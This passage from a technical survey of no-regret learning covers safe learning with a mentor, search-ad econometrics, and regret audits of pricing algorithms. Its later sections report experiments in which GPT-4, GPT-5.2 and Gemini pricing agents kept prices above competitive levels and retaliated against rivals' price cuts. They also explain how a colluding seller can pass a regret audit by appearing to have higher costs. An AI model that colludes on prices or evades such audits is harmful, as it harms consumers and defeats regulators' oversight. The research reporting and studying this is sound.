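Plaut and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 30,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk that peaks at 1 in 60,000 in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. Knowing the safe action in one section does not help predict it in the next. An agent that can query the mentor 1,000 times in a million rounds has to guess in nearly all of the sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Its chance of survival is about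 2 percent, although the mentor would certainly survive.

Their positive result requires two further assumptions:

- Using the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for an ordinary online learner to learn. In the example above, the mentor's policy could be any of 2^30,000 patterns.

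The algorithm runs exponential weights over the mentor's possible policies and occasionally queries the mentor at random to update the weights. It also asks for help if no earlier query showed the mentor taking the action under consideration in a situation close enough to the current one. Learning from the queries makes mistakes rare, and the distance check limits how much harm each mistake can do.

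If n numbers describe each situation, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), up to a logarithmic factor, and the agent makes about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) queries. The later paper lowers the number of queries to about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), in exchange for a slightly slower decline in the risk of catastrophe. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agents make this many queries:

| Numbers describing each situation | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
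|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 373,000 | 178,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |

When ten numbers describe each situation, the newer bound falls to one query per hundred rounds only after about 10^44 rounds. These results show that safe learning with help is possible in principle, but for complicated situations the guarantee amounts to near-constant supervision.

The newer paper also covers agents that must earn rewards as well as survive, in environments where an action can permanently change what is possible later. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and follow their own paths, so the agent's shortfall includes everything it loses by falling into a trap. Plaut and colleagues proved that the total shortfall still grows more slowly than T. Because the agent never sees the risks, it behaves the same way whatever they are. Its guarantee therefore covers every definition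 of catastrophe under which copying the mentor's action from a similar situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice. The proof applies this guarantee to the risk that the agent ends up in different states from the mentor.

The agent is compared with its mentor, who may be far from optimal. Plaut and colleagues note that a Bayesian method published by Vanessa Kosoy in 2019 can eventually do better than its mentor, if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But Kosoy assumes finitely many states and hypotheses about the world, and the calculations are intractable without such strong assumptions.

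### Judging hypotheses by what they earn

Oesterheld and colleagues drop the comparison with untaken actions altogether. In their theory of bounded inductive rationality, only the option the agent chooses has a defined reward. The agent estimates its reward each time it chooses, and considers hypotheses like those in the auction described earlier. It must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
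- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent has to test it by following its recommendation. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if its total rewards in those tests fall further and further behind what it promised.

The auction satisfies both conditions.

One reason to abandon regret is that minimizing it can also minimize reward. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem, in which payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's own choice. If the agent chooses option 1 with probability p, option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2 and option 2 pays p/4 more than that. Always choosing option 1 earns 3/4 per round, with a regret of 1/4. Always choosing option 2 earns only 1/4, but has no regret. Regret per round is p²/4, so a no-regret learner moves toward option 2 and earns less. A non-randomizing agent that follows the hypothesis "choose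 option 1 and expect 3/4" always earns 3/4, so an agent that meets the new criterion must come to average at least that much. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, because option 2 pays more for any given prediction.

Two agents that meet the criterion can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas no-regret learners must end up defecting. In Oesterheld and colleagues' construction, each agent tests hypotheses such as "defect and expect 5" only in rounds when the other defects. Each test then earns 1 instead of 5, so the hypothesis fails. The same theorem allows nearly any outcome in which both players earn more than 1 on average, so it does not predict cooperation.

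Against tit-for-tat, the new criterion can fail in the same way as external regret, because it is based only on the current round's reward. Suppose a hypothesis recommends defecting in every round, and promises a reward of 5 if the agent cooperated in the previous round and 1 otherwise. Defecting always earns the promised reward. If the agent cooperates in a share c of rounds, the promises average about 1 + 4c, while the agent's rewards average at most about 1 + 3c. The criterion requires the rewards to match the promises in the long run, so c must go to zero.

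Longer commitments help here too. If each decision is a plan for the next 50 rounds, cooperating in every round earns at least 147 points, whatever the agent did before. An agent that considers this plan must eventually average at least 2.94 points per round.

Traps are still a problem because the criterion requires testing. When a safe action gives a reward of 0.6, the hypothesis "try the unknown action and expect 1" always predicts a higher reward, and the agent cannot keep rejecting it without ever trying the action. If the action is a trap, the agent gets no reward from then on. Its estimates fall to zero, and it continues to satisfy both conditions.

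## Search advertisers: what preferences can be read from a no-regret learner

In the examples so far, the learner's payoffs were known and the question was how well it did. An analyst watching advertisers bid for space on a search engine can see the bids but not how much each advertiser values a click. Economists usually infer these values by assuming that bidders have reached an equilibrium, so that each bid is a best reply to the others. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) doubted that search advertisers reach an equilibrium, because advertisers keep launching and dropping ads while the platform runs experiments on them. They assumed only that advertisers have low regret.

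### One inequality for each alternative bid

Suppose an advertiser has a fixed value v per click, so its payoff is v times its clicks minus what it pays. The analyst can rerun the recorded auctions with a different bid and work out the clicks and payments that would have followed. If some fixed bid would have changed the average number of clicks by ΔP and the average payment by ΔC, it would have raised the average payoff by vΔP − ΔC. For an advertiser whose average regret is at most ε, no fixed bid can offer a larger gain than that, so

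vΔP − ΔC ≤ ε

for every alternative bid. The data supply ΔP and ΔC, which leaves one linear inequality in v and ε per bid. The pairs (v, ε) that satisfy all of them form the rationalizable set.

Suppose an advertiser varies its bid and averages 10 clicks an hour for $15. A fixed high bid would have brought 14 clicks for $27, and a fixed low bid 6 clicks for $6.

- The high bid adds 4 clicks and $12, so 4v − 12 ≤ ε, which means v ≤ 3 + ε/4.
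- The low bid removes 4 clicks and $9, so −4v + 9 ≤ ε, which means v ≥ 2.25 − ε/4.

If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth between $2.25 and $3.00 to it, and these bids cannot narrow the range further. Now suppose the low bid would have cost only $2. The lower limit becomes 3.25 − ε/4, and no value fits unless regret is at least 50 cents an hour:

| Regret allowed per hour | Values if the low bid costs $6 | Values if the low bid costs $2 |
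|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.25 to $3.00 | none |
| $0.50 | $2.125 to $3.125 | $3.125 only |
| $1.00 | $2.00 to $3.25 | $3.00 to $3.25 |

To get a single estimate, an analyst can pick the value with the smallest regret, which is $3.125 in the last column. But this precision comes from assuming that the advertiser's regret is the smallest consistent with the data. If its regret is $1, its value could be anywhere from $3.00 to $3.25.

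### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine advertising accounts from one industry on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, over one week. They chose accounts that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, because these were the most likely to use bidding software. Each account had many listings, and each listing paired an ad with a search term and had its own bid.

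For each listing, they looked for the value with the smallest relative regret, meaning the share of the best fixed bid's payoff that the advertiser missed. In the last column of the example, this is 50 cents out of $16.75, or 3 percent. In a typical account, almost 30 percent of listings had a relative regret of practically zero or less. The rest were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40 percent. Bids averaged about 60 percent of the inferred values.

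Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on the high-regret listings. The data are not enough to confirm this, because any sequence of bids fits the model if the analyst allows enough regret. A listing with a relative regret of 30 percent might also belong to an advertiser whose value changed during the week, or to one that does not minimize regret at all. Braverman and colleagues, who study how a seller can exploit learning buyers, cite the study as evidence that most Bing bidders fit the no-regret model, but these figures do not support a claim that strong.

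### Tests with known values

The Bing estimates could not be checked against the true values because nobody outside the firms knew what a click was worth to them. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, avoided this problem by assigning the values themselves. They had 120 people play advertisers in groups of five, with values of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click. Each group went through 1,500 auctions in 25 minutes.

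In the second half of the game, players with the highest value lost less than 6 percent compared with their best fixed bid, while players with the lowest value lost more than 50 percent. The low-value players should have settled for the cheap positions at the bottom of the page, but they kept bidding for better ones. An analyst who assumes low regret will take these mistaken bids as evidence of a higher value. In the auction format that search engines commonly used, the method overestimated the lowest value by 37 percent on average.

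In a later paper, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), Nisan and Noti improved the estimates by assuming only that people are more likely to behave in ways that cause less regret. They illustrated this with a laboratory game in which the first player chooses Up or Down and the second chooses Left or Right. Down pays the first player 9 against Left and 10 against Right. Up pays an unknown amount x against Left and nothing against Right. The first player chose Down 89 percent of the time, and the second chose Left 68 percent of the time.

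Regret is lowest at x ≈ 13.7, which is also the estimate you get by assuming a Nash equilibrium. Regret rises by only 0.07 for each unit below that point but by 0.61 for each unit above it, so a slightly careless player is much more likely to have an x below 13.7 than above it. Nisan and Noti weight each whole number x by exp(−3 × regret) and take the average, which is about 10.2, close to the true payoff of 10.

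Over 108 sessions of such games, this reduced the typical (root-mean-square) error from 3.25 to 2.29. In the common auction format, it reduced the error from 8.02 coins to 5.09. Guessing the average value of 33 for every bidder would have given an error of 8.49, so the original regret method was barely better than that. Two equilibrium methods were worse than the guess, with errors of 9.73 and 9.87.

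*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) compared the improved method with four others that allow for known human biases. The others came close to the true payoff more often, but they made some large errors, so their mean squared error was higher.

### Predicting bids

Another test is whether the inferred values help predict later bids. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, used two weeks of Bing data on thousands of advertisers. They estimated each advertiser's value and learning speed, then predicted its bids by assuming the advertiser kept moving its bid in the direction that would have improved its last payoff.

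While conditions stayed the same, this model's average error was 12.0 percent, slightly worse than the 10.4 percent of a standard machine-learning method that used only past bids. Noti and Syrgkanis then fitted the models to bids made at night and predicted the higher bids that the same advertisers made by day. The learning model's error was 16.5 percent, compared with 20.3 percent for the machine-learning method. Knowing what an advertiser stands to gain improves predictions when its past bids differ too much from its new ones. But Follow the Leader did almost as well, with an error of 16.8 percent, so the test does not show which learning rule advertisers use.

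The form of the utility function is also uncertain. When Noti and Syrgkanis added a term for how prominently an ad appears, the median error fell from 9.3 to 7.8 percent, and predictions improved for 68 percent of advertisers. If advertisers care about being seen as well as profitable clicks, a value per click does not fully describe what they want. The direction of the preference for visibility is unclear, because the paper describes a level that the advertiser aims for, but its formula rewards distance from that level.

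In *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, Lomys and Magnolfi (2024) extended the approach to other kinds of games, with agents whose private information changes from round to round. They applied it to large sellers of used smartphones on the marketplace Swappa and estimated average markups of $21 to $51 per device. Their method also identifies a set of possible costs, because play by no-regret learners may never settle into one pattern and several cost distributions can fit the same record.

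### Only differences in payoff matter

These methods all assume a form for the utility function and estimate its parameters. Without that assumption, an observer can learn only the differences in payoff between the learner's actions. If every action had paid 5 more in some round, the learner's total and the best fixed action's total would both be 5 higher, so regret would be the same. Exponential weights would also choose exactly as before, because every weight would be multiplied by the same extra factor. In a game, the added amount can depend on what the other players do, as long as it doesn't depend on the learner's own action.

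*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows that an observer can recover these differences by offering payments. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, give a faster method. With a single learner, it finds how far an action falls short of the best one, an amount θ, as follows:

1. Offer a bonus Δ each time the learner plays the action, and watch for N rounds. Suppose the learner's regret over these rounds is at most C√N.
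2. If the learner plays the action at least three quarters of the time, Δ can't be much below θ. Each play would add θ − Δ to regret, so θ is at most Δ + 4C/(3√N).
3. If it plays the action at most a quarter of the time, the same reasoning shows that θ is at least Δ − 4C/(3√N).
4. Test two bonuses at each stage, so that at least one of them gives a clear answer, and repeat with a narrower range.

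With C = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the margin of error in a clear test is about 0.013. The number of rounds needed to find θ to within ε is proportional to 1/ε². The learner must start each test with a fresh record, because totals from earlier tests would distort the answer. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that the learner keeps a separate record for every test, which commercial bidding software may not do.

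### Rankings that reverse

Even when payoffs are known, it is not obvious in what sense a no-regret learner prefers one action to another. Under exponential weights, the odds of playing A instead of B are exp(η(U(A) − U(B))), where U is an action's past total and η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1 and A has earned 60 and B 40, the odds are 7.4 to 1, so the learner plays A with probability 88 percent. If B then pays 1 and A nothing for 40 rounds, the totals are 60 and 80, and the learner plays A with probability 12 percent. Its ranking of the two actions has reversed, although it gives a payoff of 1 the same weight as before.

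An expected utility maximizer also changes its choices when the evidence changes. By Pearce's result, each undominated choice is optimal under some belief, but here one prior can account for the whole series of rankings. Suppose exactly one of the two actions pays in each round. The learner believes that one of them pays 52.5 percent of the time, and starts out thinking A and B are equally likely to be that one. By Bayes' rule, each time A pays, the odds in favor of A are multiplied by 0.525/0.475, or about e^0.1. When A has paid 20 more times than B, the odds are about e², or 7.4 to 1, the same as under exponential weights.

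So the reversal fits a fixed utility scale and a changing belief. But the step from belief to action doesn't fit expected utility theory, because an expected utility maximizer that was 88 percent sure of A would play A every time, not 88 percent of the time.

### The need to randomize

Always playing the favorite would make the learner predictable, and no predictable learner can have the no-regret property. Hartline gives a short proof:

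1. An opponent that knows a deterministic algorithm can work out its next action. It gives that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1.
2. After T rounds, the learner has earned nothing.
3. With two or more actions, the learner played at least one of them in no more than half the rounds. That action would have earned at least T/2.
4. The learner's regret is therefore at least T/2, however large T is.

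Flipping a coin between the two actions earns an average of 1/2 per round against this opponent, provided the opponent cannot foresee the toss. A learner that wants a guarantee against every opponent must therefore strictly prefer the coin flip to either action alone. This preference violates the independence axiom, which implies that if A is at least as good as B, a coin flip between them cannot be better than A.

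The conflict with the independence axiom is less direct than it looks, because the axiom applies to lotteries whose outcomes don't depend on how the agent chooses, and here the outcomes do. A player who believes the opponent can predict deliberate choices but not coin tosses can coherently prefer to toss a coin, since tossing it changes the payoffs the opponent can set. But when the payoffs are fixed in advance, an expected utility maximizer never gains by randomizing, because a mixture earns an average of what its parts would earn. Exponential weights randomizes in both situations because it uses the same formula for every opponent.

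### What exponential weights maximizes

Exponential weights does maximize something in each round, though not expected utility. Its probabilities p maximize

Σₐ pₐ U(a) − (1/η) Σₐ pₐ ln pₐ

The first part is the average past total payoff of the actions, weighted by the probabilities p. The second part is a reward for spreading probability, which is zero if one action has all the probability and largest if all actions are equally likely. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so U(a) − (1/η) ln pₐ is the same for every action. This makes pₐ proportional to exp(ηU(a)), which is the exponential weights formula. Economists call this representation perturbed utility.

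With η = 0.1 and totals of 20 for A and 0 for B, the values are:

| Choice | Average past payoff | Reward for spreading | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B for certain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal chances | 10 | 6.9 | 16.9 |
| A with probability 88 percent | 17.6 | 3.7 | 21.3 |

The 88 percent mixture comes out above both certain choices, which the independence axiom rules out.

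Hartline notes that exponential weights can also be described as adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each action's total and playing the action with the highest result. This learner gives no value to spreading its choices, but its favorite action changes from one draw to the next. Both descriptions imply the same probabilities in each round, so an observer who sees only how often the learner plays each action cannot tell them apart.

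Noti and Syrgkanis show that their gradient bidder also maximizes a linear approximation of the sum of past payoffs, minus a penalty on the size of the bid. The penalty keeps the bid low until enough evidence has built up. An analyst of the search data who ignored it could mistake slow learning for a low value per click.

### Cycles across menus

Exponential weights cannot produce a cycle if it uses one set of totals for every menu. If it favors A over B and B over C, then A has the highest total, and it also favors A over C. But a learner that keeps separate records for separate menus can. Suppose it faces three menus for 1,000 rounds each, with these payoffs:

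| Menu | Action that pays 1 | Action that pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A | B |
| {B, C} | B | C |
| {C, A} | C | A |

The learner's regret is only about 10 on each menu, as in the earlier two-action example with a gap of 1. It chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in 99 percent of rounds.

A yields 1 when the alternative is B and nothing when the alternative is C, so the menu carries information about the payoffs. An expected utility maximizer that knew the table would make the same choices, even though they appear to violate transitivity. In an example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant prefers salmon to steak, but orders steak after hearing that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs, because the longer menu suggests that the cook can be trusted to prepare a steak well.

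If each action's payoff is the same on every menu, a low-regret learner's choices can form a lasting cycle only among actions that are almost equally good. Suppose C's payoff is always g lower than A's. Choosing C over A in 10,000 rounds adds 10,000g to regret, which stays within the guaranteed limit of 59 only if g is at most 0.0059.

A trader could still try to charge the learner for going around the cycle. Suppose the learner holds B, and the trader offers A for B, then C for A, then B for C, each time for a fee f, repeating any offer that the learner declines. Let a, b and c be the values of holding each item for one round. Compared with keeping what it has, the learner loses b − a + f on the first trade, a − c + f on the second and c − b + f on the third. The values cancel, so each cycle costs the learner 3f.

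These losses count toward regret, since the learner could always have kept its item. Apart from an unfinished last cycle, the total fees are therefore at most the sum of the regrets on the three menus. With 10,000 offers on each menu, and payoffs between 0 and 1 after fees, the trader can expect to collect at most about 177 in fees from the 30,000 offers. The average fee per offer approaches zero over time, but the total can keep growing like √T, as the bookmaker's profit did.

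### Fees for switching

A bound on external regret does not limit the total fees a learner pays for changing actions, because each fee depends on what the learner did in the previous round. Suppose the learner pays 1 each time it changes actions. If there are two actions and they always have equal payoffs, exponential weights with a new random draw each round switches about half the time. Over 10,000 rounds, it pays about 5,000 in fees, although its external regret is zero.

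Reusing the same random draw avoids most of these fees. With two actions, the learner can pick a random number between 0 and 1 at the start and play A whenever the exponential weights formula gives A a probability above that number. The chance of playing A in each round is the same as before, but the learner switches only when the probability crosses the number. Since one round's payoffs change the probability by at most η/4, the expected number of switches is at most ηT/4. With the best fixed learning rate, this equals √(T ln 2 / 2), or about 59 in 10,000 rounds. Regret has the same upper bound, so regret and fees together come to at most about 118.

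A similar result for N actions follows from Hartline's analysis of a learner that gives each action a random bonus once, at the start, and then in each round plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, including the bonus. Over T rounds, the expected number of switches is at most √(T(1 + ln N)), and regret is at most twice that. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, the limits are about 281 switches and a regret of 562.

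If the learner sees only the payoffs of the actions it takes, it can limit its switches by repeating each action for a block of rounds, as in Arora and colleagues' method for opponents with short memories. Regret and fees together then grow like T^(2/3) instead of √T. Ofer Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

The limits for a learner that reuses its random draw hold only if the opponent fixes the payoffs in advance. An opponent that watches the learner can eventually predict its moves, as with sampled fictitious play that reuses old coin tosses. The opponent can then reward only the action the learner is not about to choose, so that the learner earns nothing and pays the switching fee in every round.

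## Pricing algorithms and language models tested for regret

Two competing sellers that both charge a high price are much like two players who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, since each could earn more in the current round by undercutting the other. Economists call prices above the single-round Nash equilibrium supracompetitive, and have tested whether software learns to charge them.

### Two ways that software keeps prices high

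In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues simulated sellers that used an algorithm called Q-learning. It estimated the long-run value of each possible price, given the previous round's prices, and usually picked the price with the highest estimate. According to Hartline, the sellers learned a pattern like tit-for-tat that kept prices high, although nobody had programmed them to. Other economists, including Arnoud den Boer, examined the same algorithm and concluded that the simulations did not show that it systematically learns to collude.

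Q-learning without memory of the last round cannot learn tit-for-tat, but in some simulations it still ends up with high prices. It treats past profits from each price as draws from a fixed distribution, even though the rival is also changing its prices, and the resulting errors can favor high prices.

Given enough time, algorithms with regret guarantees mostly compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven learning algorithms in every pairing for 10 million periods. Two firms sell identical goods that cost 0.10 per unit, and each picks one of 21 prices from 0.10 to 0.36. The firm with the lower price sells all 1,000 units, and firms with equal prices split the sales. In the symmetric equilibria, both firms charge at most two price steps above cost.

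Of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm, 20 ended in that region. UCB favors actions it has tried less often, and its guarantee assumes that payoffs are independent draws. When UCB played against itself, prices stayed near the ceiling. Bichler and colleagues also cite a proof that low swap regret limits each firm's average profit in this market to the margin of a single price step, but low external regret does not.

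Pairs of algorithms that saw only their own profits took a median of 600,000 periods to settle. The regret bound for such learners, 2.63 √(T N ln N) for N prices over T periods, may explain why. With 21 prices, the bound is too loose to rule out any level of regret after 300 periods. After 2,000 periods it still allows a regret of 47 percent of monopoly profit per period, and only after about 177,000 periods does the allowed regret per period fall to the margin of one price step.

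### Swap regret as a legal test

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that regulators audit sellers for swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. They count a seller as competing if each price it charges is close to a best reply to the conditions under which it charged that price, including the other sellers' prices. Any seller can meet this standard, whatever the others do, by using an algorithm with vanishing swap regret.

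External regret would be too weak a test, as one of their examples shows. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two goods are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. In the example, seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can tell when a buyer values both goods at 0.5 or less, and charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

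Seller 1 then earns about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price, 0.52, would have earned 0.177, so external regret is slightly negative. But charging 0.52 instead of 0.66 and keeping the low price for low-value buyers would have earned 0.197. Swap regret is therefore about 0.019 per buyer, or 11 percent of the seller's profit.

The problem remains when neither seller has private information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, constructed a market in which one seller leads a mean-based learner to charge high prices in a constant fraction of rounds. Both sellers have vanishing external regret and earn more than in any correlated equilibrium.

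Hartline, Long and Zhang also reject policy regret as a standard in their 2024 paper, because a seller that keeps its policy regret low may learn that a high price is profitable when its rivals match it. They regard that outcome as collusion, so their audit would fail a seller for the kind of cooperation that earns the most against tit-for-tat.

### How the audit works

The auditor does not know what the seller would have sold at other prices, or what its costs are. The 2024 audit deals with both problems as follows:

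1. In each round, the seller records the probability it gave to every price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold.
2. The auditor divides the quantity sold by the probability of the price that the seller drew, and enters zero for every other price. A sale at a price with a 5 percent probability thus counts as 20 sales. These estimates are correct on average.
3. For each price p, the auditor finds the replacement q that would have added the most profit, and adds up these gains.
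4. The auditor repeats this for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest total. The gain from each replacement is linear in the cost, as it was in the value of a click for search advertisers, so this step is easy.
5. The auditor adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the result is at most 2r, where r is the target for average regret.

Suppose there are k possible prices, the highest is p̄, and the seller gives each one a probability of at least π in every round. The number of rounds that is enough for the audit to be right with probability 1 − α is

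T = 8 (k p̄ / r)² (1/π + 1)² ln(2k²/α)

(The theorem itself has a 2 in place of the 8, but its proof requires a margin of error of at most r/2, which makes the number four times as large.) With ten prices up to $1, a regret target of 5 cents and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives:

| Minimum probability of each price | Most that random pricing can add to regret, per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
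| 10% | $1.00 | 321 million |
| 1% | $0.10 | 27 billion |
| 0.1% | $0.01 | 2.7 trillion |

In the first row, the seller picks every price at random. Even if it changed its price every second, it would need ten years to collect the data. Only in the last row is the possible cost of random pricing below the regret target. These are worst-case figures, so less data may be enough in practice, but the proof does not show that the audit is practical for an ordinary shop.

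The 2025 version no longer requires the seller to use every price. Since demand falls as the price rises, the auditor assumes that an unused price would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller used. If the seller used no lower price, the auditor assumes a certain sale. This overstates regret, so a seller that passes has low regret even under the least favorable assumption.

### Sellers that pass by appearing to have higher costs

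Hartline, Wang and Zhang found that a seller with supracompetitive prices can look competitive if the auditor considers too wide a range of costs. They simulated two Q-learning sellers, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, in 100 runs of a million rounds each. In most runs the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium.

Seller 1's estimated swap regret was about 0.012 per round at its true cost, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. An auditor with a threshold of 0.006 who considered both costs plausible would have let the seller pass. The estimate is lower at 0.3 because a price of 0.60 is the best reply to a rival's price of 0.65 for a firm whose cost is about 0.26. From prices alone, a colluding seller with low costs looks like an honest one with high costs, so the auditor has to investigate costs separately.

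This comparison leaves out the margin of error. The simulated sellers picked a random price only 1 percent of the time, from a list of 19. With so little exploration, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 150 after a million rounds, far above the threshold of 0.006. The full audit would fail these sellers, but it would also fail an honest seller that explored as rarely.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as sellers

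In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), GPT-4 sets prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. The products differ, so the firm with the higher price still makes some sales. Each unit costs 1. The equilibrium price is 1.47, and joint profit is highest when both firms charge 1.92.

Each agent's instructions were to maximize long-run profit. Its input included its own cost, a price ceiling, both firms' prices over the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits, but not the demand function or the fact that its rival was a language model. It could also leave notes for its next decision.

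Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices ended above the equilibrium under both. Prices averaged 1.69 under the prompt that mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The other prompt, which instead repeated the importance of profit, led to higher prices, in some runs above 1.92.

Some of these prices are strictly dominated in the single-period game. Under the experiment's demand function, a firm with no competitor would charge about 1.80, and a competitor can only lower that best price. A price of 1.80 therefore earns more than any higher price, whatever the rival charges. If both firms charge 1.92, each earns 33.75 per period. Either could earn about 41.2 by cutting its price to 1.66 while the other kept charging 1.92, so each firm's external regret grows by about 7.4 per period.

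The high prices were not necessarily a mistake, because the agents did not know the demand function and so could not have known that these prices were dominated. Agents also retaliated against price cuts, on average lowering their own prices for several periods after a rival did. However, cooperation cannot explain both firms charging more than 1.92, because this lowers their joint profit.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of retaliation affected the prices. They rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. The agents then set substantially higher prices.

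A February 2026 repeat of the experiment used GPT-5.2 and the prompt that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the equilibrium price to the joint-profit price. Average profit per firm was 27.19, about 43 percent of the way from the equilibrium profit of 22.29 to the joint-profit level of 33.75. Two firms that always charged 1.79 would have earned 32.5 each, so prices must have varied a lot around the average.

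An earlier auction experiment gave GPT-4 much better information about its payoffs. Two agents bid for an item worth the same known amount to both, and the winner paid its own bid. After each auction, an agent learned the lowest bid that would have won, so it could work out what other bids would have earned. In equilibrium, both bid the full value and earn nothing. Each agent earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value when the prompt stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, and 0.6 percent when it stressed that higher bids win more often. If both agents bid the same amount below the value, either could nearly double its profit in that round by bidding a cent more. So agents that bid low can have high external regret even when they have the information to calculate it.

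### Newer models against learning algorithms

Bichler and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash in the market where the cheaper firm sells everything. They used it in several ways, including these two:

- A single-price agent chooses a price every period and sees the rival's past prices.
- A probability agent sets a probability for each of the 21 prices every 25 periods and sees only a summary of its own sales and profits.

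The model was given its own cost but no information about how demand worked. No price in this market is strictly dominated, because every price earns nothing when the rival sells at cost. The experiments therefore don't test whether the model avoids dominated choices, but they do show how well no-regret learners perform over short horizons.

The probability agent played ten runs of 2,000 periods against each of four learning algorithms, including Exp3 and a version of Blum and Mansour's swap-regret method. It earned 71 to 72 percent of the two firms' combined profit, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still trying out high prices. Low long-run swap regret did little to help a learner that needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach it. Exp3 was also easier to beat because the settings chosen for it made it pick prices at random 30 percent of the time.

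Faster learners reversed the result. Coin betting, an algorithm that calculates what every price would have earned, kept its price one or two steps below the single-price agent's and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 periods. The agent abandoned its high price only after about 200 periods. In a 100-period run against a form of fictitious play that gives more weight to recent prices, the agent earned 46 percent of the profit overall but only about 35 percent in the last 40 periods. Both opponents could exploit the agent's high prices without planning ahead or knowing how it worked.

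Another opponent raised its price by one step after every sale and lowered it by one step after a period without sales. The single-price agent matched it from period 3 onward, and by period 21 both were charging the maximum and earning 130 per period. The agent would have averaged about 185 per period if it had stayed one step below the maximum, because the opponent would then have alternated between matching its price and charging one step more. That average accounts for the opponent's reactions, so the agent had positive policy regret as well as external regret, although Bichler and colleagues present its behavior as quick adaptation.

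Two agents based on the same model could also end up with very unequal profits. In one run, a single-price agent charged the maximum of 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. Its rival, which reset its price probabilities every period, matched that price two thirds of the time, undercut it by one step otherwise, and earned 66 percent of the profit. The single-price agent earned about 87 per period. A constant price of 0.334 would have earned it 234 against the same rival prices, so its external regret was at least 147 per period, more than half of the 260 that a monopolist would earn. The agent might have gained less than this by lowering its price, because the rival might have responded.

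Bichler and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Terra in runs of 300 periods. With its reasoning mode off, two agents charged the maximum in almost every period and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, prices stayed high, but one agent took 96 percent of the profit. They ran each setting only once, so the results don't establish that reasoning caused the difference.

These runs cannot establish whether a language model is a no-regret learner, because any finite record is compatible with vanishing regret. Bichler and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the probability agent's behavior, and it predicted the agent's final prices well. They found that the formula's external regret grows in proportion to time against some fixed sequences of rival prices. If the model behaves like the formula on such sequences, it has no general no-regret guarantee, but they showed this regret growth only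 for the formula.

### Testing and training for low regret

A more direct approach is to give a model a sequence of decisions and measure how its regret grows. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with language models in online learning problems and repeated games. They checked whether regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and reported cases in which it grew in proportion to that number. Results for models from 2024 are weak evidence about current ones.

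They also proposed training models to minimize their own regret, using a "regret-loss" that, unlike ordinary supervised training, requires no examples of good decisions. They proved that, under certain conditions, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained this way implements a known no-regret algorithm.

*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends this to models that output a probability for each action. For standard test sequences, training can settle on a smoothed form of fictitious play with a step size of about 1/√T, which shrinks as fast as the best learning rate for exponential weights. The paper also introduces a training loss based on swap regret. The analysis covers a network with a single attention layer, far simpler than the models that set prices in these experiments.
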